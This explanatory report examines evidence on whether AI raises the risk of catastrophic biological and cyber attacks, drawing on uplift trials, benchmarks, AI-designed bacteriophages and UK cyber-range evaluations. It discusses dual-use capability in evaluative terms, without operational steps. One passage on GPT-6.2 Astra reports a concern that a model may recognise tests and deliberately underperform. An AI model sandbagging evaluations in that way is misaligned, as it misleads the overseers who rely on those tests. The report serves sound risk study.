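Ransomware services have caused many of the losses from cybercrime, but the costliest single attack came from a state. In June 2017 attackers planted malicious code, later known as NotPetya, in an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine. The code looked like ransomware, but most victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread automatically from computer to computer and soon reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

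About 50,000 victims would have to pay LockBit's average ransom to reach that sum, though victims lost more than the ransoms they paid. State attackers had the skill and patience to compromise a trusted supplier, but much of the damage came from how far the code spread after they released it. A less capable attacker who obtained similar code might have done comparable damage.

Part of that capability came from the US National Security Agency. NotPetya used a method of breaking into Windows computers that the agency had developed and that unknown hackers had published two months earlier. A month before NotPetya, the WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, had used the same method to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupt hospitals across England. The leak had an access effect, and it led to very large attacks as well as small ones.

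But states carried out both attacks, even though anyone could download the leaked tool. Criminals used it too, without causing anything on the scale of NotPetya. They may have lacked other skills, which AI could provide. Or they may have seen no profit in uncontrolled destruction, in which case wider access would matter less.

### Why most attackers choose simple methods

The argument that attackers can substitute simple weapons for complicated ones leaves the same uncertainty about motive and means. An attacker who cannot easily get a complicated weapon can usually find a simple one, and simple weapons are cheap, familiar and less likely to fail. *The Tendency of Terrorist Organizations to Explosive Attacks* reports that bombings and other explosions made up 88,255 of the 181,691 attacks recorded worldwide between 1970 and 2017. Simple methods can also kill many people, as when a man killed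 86 by driving a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016. On this view, AI that helped with difficult weapons would change little, because most attackers would have no reason to use it.

Clauset and his co-authors expect that restricting some weapons will lead attackers to choose others that are harder to restrict. If attackers respond to cost and difficulty in this way, they might also switch to a more destructive weapon once it became easier to obtain. Their past preference for guns and bombs reflects how hard the alternatives were, so it may not last if the alternatives become easier.

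The usual reply, which Amodei makes, is that even if the motive is very rare, one person who has it is enough. Someone who wants to end humanity gains nothing from a small attack, so such people would not appear in the record of past attacks while the weapons they wanted were out of reach. We therefore cannot tell from the record how many of them there are.

Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. In the early 1990s it had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories, a scientist with graduate training in virology and years with little police attention. Its repeated biological attacks all failed, and it then turned to chemical weapons, killing 13 people and injuring thousands in the Tokyo subway attack. Sceptics see a group with far more resources than any lone attacker that still could not complete the hard steps. Those more worried about AI answer that the cult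 clearly wanted mass death and that some of its attacks failed because it lacked knowledge. In one, it released a strain of bacteria used for vaccines that was harmless to healthy people. A capable adviser might have caught that mistake, but the cult also had trouble with production and dispersal, where advice may have helped less. Its switch to chemical weapons is also evidence that attackers substitute one weapon for another, although the cult chose the most destructive option it could make work rather than the simplest.

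### Whether the record still applies

Past attacks can help predict future ones if the process that produces them stays much the same. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, argue that because attack sizes follow a smooth distribution, data on much smaller attacks may be enough to estimate the odds of large ones accurately. Their original study offers some support. Using all attacks from 1968 to 2007 except the one on New York in 2001, they estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack of that size in those 40 years. They got a similar answer using only attacks before 2001, so the risk of such an attack was partly foreseeable from the earlier record, even though the 2001 attack was more than five times as deadly as the next largest.

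Predicting an epidemic would mean extrapolating much further beyond the data. Suppose an attack as deadly as the one on New York had a 30% chance of happening over 40 years, which is a rate of about once in 112 years. With a = 1.4, an attack that killed 2.5 million people would be about 14,000 times as rare, or once in roughly 1.5 million years. But Righetti's central estimate for lone attackers is about one such epidemic in a thousand years. A curve fitted mostly to bombings and shootings, which cannot kill millions at once, doesn't account for how a contagious disease spreads.

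No known attack since 1968 has started an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, but that does not settle the matter either. If the chance of such an attack had been 1% every year, the probability of 58 years without one would still be about 56%. Only a yearly chance above roughly 5% would be hard to reconcile with the record, and Righetti's entire range is below that.

A simple model in the 2007 study suggests how technology could change the pattern even for conventional attacks. It assumes that a plot's potential harm grows exponentially with planning time, while at every stage the police may stop the plotters or the plotters may give up. These assumptions produce a power law in which a is the rate at which plots fail divided by the rate at which their potential harm grows. If plots fail at a rate of 14% a month and potential harm grows at 10% a month, a is 1.4. If AI doubled the growth rate,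 a would fall to 0.7 and the tail would become much heavier. If AI instead helped the police enough to double the failure rate, a would rise to 2.8. Clauset and his co-authors call this a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, but it shows that a stable exponent may reflect a balance between attackers and defenders that could change.

The record of past attacks is a better guide to cyberattacks than to biological attacks, because attackers have carried out infrastructure-scale cyberattacks and skilled developers have sold their tools to less skilled criminals. Those sales led to thousands of limited attacks and a few that disrupted whole industries. Hardly anyone has been able to cause an epidemic, so there is no comparable record of what happens when more people can.

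## Experiments on whether AI helps people do laboratory biology

Researchers cannot observe what happens when many more people become able to start an epidemic, so they run uplift trials. One group of volunteers uses AI and the internet, another uses only the internet, and researchers compare how well both do the same task. Volunteers cannot safely make a weapon, so they do harmless tasks that need similar skills, or write plans that nobody carries out. These trials help estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many people would try or how many would die.

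### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest such trial in a laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

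The 153 participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

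Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

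| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Measuring small volumes of liquid** | 82% | 78% |
| **Growing human cells (core)** | 69% | 55% |
| **Assembling DNA (core)** | 16% | 18% |
| **Producing a harmless virus (core)** | 18% | 12% |
| **Measuring RNA** | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without it, a gap that would seldom arise by chance.

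Only nine people in the trial succeeded, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The designers had planned for higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The experts and superforecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* were also too optimistic. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

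Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. People with AI also got further before they failed, and they had a higher completion rate than people without AI on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

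The trial gives no sign that gains compound across steps. The model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly below its estimate for a single task. In Olvera's seven-step example, by contrast, a 1.4-fold improvement at every step raised the overall chance of success about tenfold.

The people who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at the others. If the three core tasks had been independent, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The real figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Even so, too few people completed all three tasks to tell whether AI helps able beginners more or less than the average novice.

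### Why most participants failed

The chat records suggest that AI helped with some tasks and misled people on others. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA went worse, because they had to choose the right pieces and materials first, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told the Economist that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (reprinted in Hindustan Times).

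Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although many laboratory problems are visible. But participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it is not clear that heavier use would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

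SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about virology, later reviewed the chat records and laboratory notebooks with RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 article by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports the results. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right pieces of DNA. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those, and only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work in their final attempt. So the gap between the 56 and the 12 who went on to complete the assembly task, which had looked like a failure of hands-on skill, was partly due to wrong pieces or methods.

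On that count, 12 of the 29 people who could have succeeded did so, or 41%. If the other 31 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate in the laboratory, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, a substantial part of the failures that seemed to come from missing skill may have come from bad advice, which better models can correct.

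Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. The original trial is therefore a weak guide to how much today's models would help a novice. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Written tests

People do far better on written biology tests when they have AI. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and respondents must pick all the correct ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave this test and seven others to people with little or no experience of complex biology.

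| Who took the virology test | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Novices with the internet only** | 5% |
| **Experts without AI** | 22% |
| **Novices with AI** | 28% |
| **Recent AI models alone** | 55–61% |

The novices gained a lot, but the comparison with experts is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks in the study. Only ten novices took the written tests, switching between working with AI and without it. The models in the last row are also newer than those the novices used, so the gap between 28% and 55% does not measure how much of the models' ability the novices failed to use. However, Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same period as the novices' models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

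Across all eight tests, accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and a little over 17% for novices with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology task in which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper already provided the help people would otherwise have needed from AI. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it fits the idea that much of AI's value to a novice comes from finding and sorting information.

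### Planning trials

Planning trials come closer to misuse, but participants only write a plan for obtaining or making a biological weapon, which specialists then grade. When Anthropic ran such a trial in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4, novices who could use the model scored 2.53 times as high as novices with only the internet. The result contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, uplift studies of this kind had typically involved only eight to ten people.

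A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work, because a plan that gets nine essential points right and one wrong may score 90% and still fail. After an earlier trial in 2025, Anthropic noted that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Plan scores alone therefore cannot establish Amodei's claim about "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success."

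Newer trials may no longer use the internet as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial that compared novices using Beam, the company's own model, with novices using Kimi K3, which was already available. Specialists graded the plans on 14 points, and Reflection describes the result as not statistically significant. Reflection wanted to know how much danger releasing Beam would add to what people could already get. That is a sensible question for a developer, but even if the two models were equally helpful, both might still help novices much more than the internet does. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

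### Why written and laboratory results diverge

Experts write the questions on a written test, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter, so a novice can give a model the whole problem. In a laboratory, the novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then decide which details to describe. Hong and colleagues share Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concern that novices cannot spot bad advice, and add that novices may not know what to ask next.

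Existing tests also use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory data, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026). In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many older tests can no longer distinguish between models, but that models have recently improved on the harder tasks that seem most relevant to real risks.

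The scoring also differs, because a written test gives credit for each correct answer, while the core sequence gave credit only to people who did everything right. One contaminated flask or wrong piece of DNA could undo weeks of work. The same improvement in knowledge can therefore raise test scores a lot but barely change the number of finished viruses. This explains why people with AI could be ahead at nearly every intermediate step in the Active Site trial without finishing more often.

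### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The remaining explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the fullest case for this in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on the history of state and terrorist programmes. She argues that scientists learn much of what they need by working alongside people who already know it, and that a programme must also keep such a team together, which secrecy makes harder. Well-funded state laboratories struggled to repeat each other's work even when they had the documents. If that is right, AI supplies more of the kind of information found in documents, which was never the main shortage, and a lone attacker is worse off than a state because they have nobody to learn from.

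In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak replied in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids within days under supervision, or weeks without it. They estimate that it takes weeks to months to learn to follow a whole protocol correctly and recognise common failures, months to years to learn to adapt a protocol to new conditions, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure.

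Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier. But they claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so a beginner's inexperience offers little protection. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who take part each year in an international competition to engineer living things. They add that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

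Students in such competitions usually have teachers and a proper laboratory, so they are a poor model for someone working in secret. A bigger problem is that a public article cannot describe the simplest route in detail, so readers have to take the claim about it partly on trust. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence has the opposite limitation, because it comes largely from programmes that wanted large numbers of reliable weapons, and a less ambitious attacker might need less skill.

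Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. Growing human cells requires clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Specialists had expected beginners to find it hard, yet 55% of participants with only the internet managed it, which favours Jia and colleagues. But even with the laboratory, equipment and materials provided, only about one participant in 17 completed the core sequence. Eight weeks may have been too short, since some of the skills take months to learn, and a real attacker would have no such deadline. However, an attacker would first have to set up the laboratory, which the trial did not test.

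If basic skills are as easy to learn as Jia and colleagues think, AI would matter less for teaching them than for replacing the expert judgement that takes years to acquire. Models now outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures something close to that judgement. So one could accept that tacit knowledge has been a barrier in the past and still worry about AI. It remains uncertain whether a novice can use the models' advice, because wrong diagnoses are stated as confidently as right ones.

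### Which gains matter for catastrophic attacks

None of the trials measures how severe an attack would be, and the same uplift can have very different consequences depending on which task it affects. Using the baseline figures from the earlier worked example, and assuming the number of attempts stays the same, making one step towards an epidemic 20% more likely to succeed would add as many expected deaths as doubling the success rate of every limited attack. An average over many tasks, such as the estimate of 1.4, can hide the gain that would add the most expected deaths.

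Hard steps also leave more room for improvement. Perfect help with a step that already works nine times in ten would raise the overall chance of success by only 11%, while a step that works one time in 20 could in principle improve twentyfold. In the Active Site trial, the two hardest core tasks were assembling DNA, where people with AI did slightly worse, and producing the virus, where they did somewhat better. Both tasks had so few successes that the true effects could be quite different from those observed. The virus was also simpler to make than most dangerous viruses, so even a precise estimate would need adjusting before anyone applied it to a pandemic-class attack.

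The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of task. Suppose a novice who tries to start an epidemic has one chance in 10,000 of completing every step, and an expert has one in ten. If AI makes both of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it adds four percentage points to the expert's chance and 0.004 points to the novice's. Helping one expert would then add as much risk as helping a thousand novices. Amodei may be right that far more novices than experts would want to try, but no trial has measured whether the ratio is anywhere near a thousand to one.

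There is less evidence on experts, and it comes from written tasks. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment with GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about steps in making a biological weapon. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic found that access to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled PhD-level biologists' scores on a virus-reconstruction task, compared with the internet alone.

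Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview involved 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and those without it averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The average score with AI was 1.7 times the average without it. This ratio is smaller than the 2.53 for novices in 2025, partly because people who start higher have less room to improve. A perfect score would be only 2.7 times the biologists' unaided average.

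*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. In the laboratory, experts might gain more than novices because they can spot bad advice and carry out good advice, or less because they need less help. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary research, where scientists usually have colleagues to ask, so a person working in secret or in an unfamiliar branch of biology might gain more.

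Active Site suggests repeating its trial with other groups, such as PhD students. The tasks would have to be harder, because if most experts succeeded without AI, the trial could not measure much improvement from using it.

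## Tests of AI on new pathogens and large-scale cyberattacks

In uplift trials, volunteers attempt tasks that experts can already do, so the trials reveal little about the ceiling effect. Researchers look for that effect by testing whether an AI model can design a working organism unlike any in nature, or break into well-protected computer systems without human help. Skilled people can already break into such systems, so the cyber tests also provide evidence about access.

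### What biological design tools can do

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, examined three design problems, in order of increasing difficulty: designing a single molecule, such as a protein or a toxin; changing an existing pathogen so that it causes worse disease; and designing a virus from scratch.

The committee concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that the tools of early 2025 could design toxins and other fairly simple molecules. Toxins are not contagious, so it expected any harm from them to stay local. The tools were much less useful for changing a pathogen, because AI models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. No tool could design a new virus, and the data needed to train one did not exist. On this assessment, design tools might have made some limited attacks worse but had done little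 to make an attack that could cause a pandemic more likely.

The Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* that a laboratory would have to produce and test an AI-generated design before anyone knew whether it had any practical use. It also reports that NIST, the US standards agency, is concerned that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI. This could make a pathogen easier to obtain, but it would not make it deadlier.

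### AI-written viruses that infect bacteria

Six months after the National Academies published their review, a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, made progress on the hardest of the three problems. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Claudia Driscoll and colleagues reported that AI had written complete genomes for working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The models had learned patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text.

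The team made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Several of the new viruses outgrew the natural virus used as a template, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. All the genes in each design had to work together, whereas earlier tools had mostly designed one protein at a time.

These viruses are a long way from a new human pathogen. The template is one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. Viruses that cause epidemics in people usually have genomes several times as long. The team also started from a known virus and its relatives rather than designing one from scratch, and the developers of the underlying models had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the main training data.

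A bigger difference is that human viruses are harder to test. About 95% of the designs failed, which hardly matters with bacteriophages because researchers can quickly try hundreds of them on dishes of bacteria. A virus that spreads among people has to enter human cells, withstand the immune system and pass from one person to the next, and experiments on cells and animals only imperfectly predict whether it will. Someone with 300 designs for a human virus would therefore struggle to tell which ones worked, if any did.

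*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study, as of September 2026, in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and experiments had confirmed that it worked. The lack of published studies is weaker evidence here than in most fields, because responsible scientists would refuse to run such an experiment and a secret programme would not publish it. The review also describes systems that connect AI design to automated construction and testing, and use the results of each round to improve the next. So far, researchers have used these systems mainly to engineer proteins.

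General AI models are also becoming able to operate biological design tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could choose such tools and take the first steps in using them. Sandbrink predicted this convergence in 2023, and it could give less specialised users access to the tools. It would increase the maximum harm an attack could cause only if the agents could also produce better designs than experts can, which Lee and colleagues say still needs testing.

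### Brent and McKelvey's claim about chatbots

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further, arguing that general chatbots could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They questioned three leading models from 2024 and judged that the answers would accurately guide a user through the main stages of making a known virus. They also thought that developers' safety tests relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. As one counterexample, they cited a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to build the large bomb he used in Oslo in 2011.

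Critics reply that getting an accurate answer from an AI is very different from making a virus. Brent and McKelvey did not test whether beginners could follow the advice. A bomb-maker's success is also limited evidence about work with living material, which can die or become contaminated without any visible sign.

The Active Site trial later tested part of the claim, using newer models and a harmless virus. Its results suggest that Brent and McKelvey overstated what the models of 2024 could do for an untrained person. Their paper also recommends testing each task a person would have to complete. Such tests would be useful whether or not the paper is right about tacit knowledge, because they would show where people fail.

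Experts already know how to make this virus, so even if the claim is correct, it concerns who can make the virus rather than how severe the worst possible attack could be.

### How AI can help experts without making new weapons possible

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report it published with the model in June 2026, concludes that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. It reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

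Both findings can be true, because a very small chance can increase greatly and still be very small. Suppose a well-funded team has a 20% chance of making a weapon from a known pathogen and a 1 in 100,000 chance of creating a novel weapon that would do far more harm than any past epidemic. If AI doubles both chances, they rise to 40% and 1 in 50,000, and the team would still almost certainly fail to create the novel weapon.

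AI might also help mostly by saving time. If a model did a year of background research in a month, a state laboratory would gain a lot but might end up with the same weapon it would have built without the model.

In the numerical example, AI doubles the rate of attacks as severe as those a known pathogen can cause, while the rate of anything worse remains negligible. Known pathogens may be dangerous enough for that to matter a great deal, since Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic is already in the millions of deaths. A finding that a model has not crossed the threshold for novel weapons is therefore evidence about the maximum severity of attacks, but gives little reassurance about catastrophic attacks in general.

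Both findings are also a developer's judgements about its own product. Anthropic's trial measured how well PhD-level biologists planned an attack, and specialists could grade the plans against what they already knew. Nobody could grade a design for a truly new pathogen this way, because the only sure test would be to make it.

SecureBio, an outside tester, evaluated versions of OpenAI's most recent flagship model with and without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump in biological ability. OpenAI rates the model's risk as High, the second-highest level, for biology and chemistry, and as Critical, the highest, for cybersecurity.

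This gap may exist partly because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a program works. Models can therefore practise far more on software than on living things.

OpenAI has started to test for scientific originality, which comes closer than a written exam to measuring how severe an attack AI could enable. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have seen the answers during training. In another test, the model has to invent methods for computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. An outside firm also asked the model to modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Success on such tasks would suggest that a model could contribute to new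 science, but it would not show that anyone could turn the model's ideas into a pathogen.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical level. He worries that a model may realise it is being tested and deliberately do badly. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. No one has shown that it deliberately did badly on the biology tests, but if it did, the lack of a large rise in scores would be less reassuring.

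### The British cyber ranges

The clearest evidence of progress in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

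The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs machinery in places such as factories and power plants. AISI cautioned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed both ranges.

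AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results for Zero Energy, the hardest range so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both Astra models solved it by routes that AISI had not intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs.

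| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** (company network) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** (better-protected company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
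| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could be chance, because ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts probably has a true rate of at least 74%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

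These results also limit how far Olvera's argument about long chains of steps applies to computing. If each of 32 steps had an independent 50% chance of working, an attacker would complete them all about once in four billion attempts. Completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts is equivalent to a success rate of about 96% at each step. A model can retry a failed step immediately with little loss of time or money, whereas a failed laboratory step can waste weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace.

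AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the estimates for the newest models are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI does not offer the trend as a forecast.

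The Zero Energy result is limited because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. The test therefore shows what the models could do after getting a foothold, but it doesn't show whether they could have got in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' behaviour suggested they could do more than the test measured.

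### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

AISI's ranges test whether a model can take over a network. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra depends more on whether the model can find unknown flaws in real products and work out how to exploit them. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

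OpenAI based this on several kinds of test. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark in which models must turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system, both designed to resist attack.

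The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 14% | 63% |
| **Medium** | 15% | 30% |
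| **Hard** | 17% | 39% |
| **Elite** | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, which also refers to hardened systems. The difference may be in how well protected the systems are, because a well-protected browser can still have weaknesses that the most secure systems lack. Some of Irregular's test systems also had protections turned off. In one case, Astra exploited a flaw in a browser component, but in ordinary use an attacker would also have had to defeat another layer of defence.

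Later models have improved but still face that limit. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra turned recently disclosed browser flaws into working attacks in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests, the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

Skilled people also find unknown flaws, and states have used them in very large attacks, so none of this shows that AI can do something in computing that no human team could. But a model can now do similar work quickly and cheaply. According to Mathur, AISI estimated that a successful run on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete a range that had taken AISI five months to build. If criminals gained these abilities, the access effect could make attacks that now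 need a rare team of specialists much more common.

### From one network to an infrastructure-scale attack

A model that takes over one company's network has carried out a limited attack, unless many others depend on that company. An infrastructure-scale attack would usually require the attacker to deal with defenders who respond, and either interfere with physical equipment or stop the computer systems a service relies on. It would also have to reach enough victims and keep services down long enough to do serious damage. The simulations test some of these requirements better than others.

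These tests are least informative about how live defenders would affect an attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that Zero Energy was a small network on which neither people nor AI responded to the attack. In the earlier ranges, models were not penalized for setting off alarms. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, an attacker who would otherwise always succeed would finish only about 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, the figure would be about 72%. The quality of monitoring can therefore matter as much as the attacker's technical skill.

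Irregular's results suggest that Astra was little better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. It succeeded at 52% of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol, although it had improved on every other kind of task. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who said the results on Zero Energy were not evidence that a model could get past a capable security team. He also warned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The results are therefore more worrying for an organisation that doesn't monitor its systems at night than for a utility with a skilled security team on duty.

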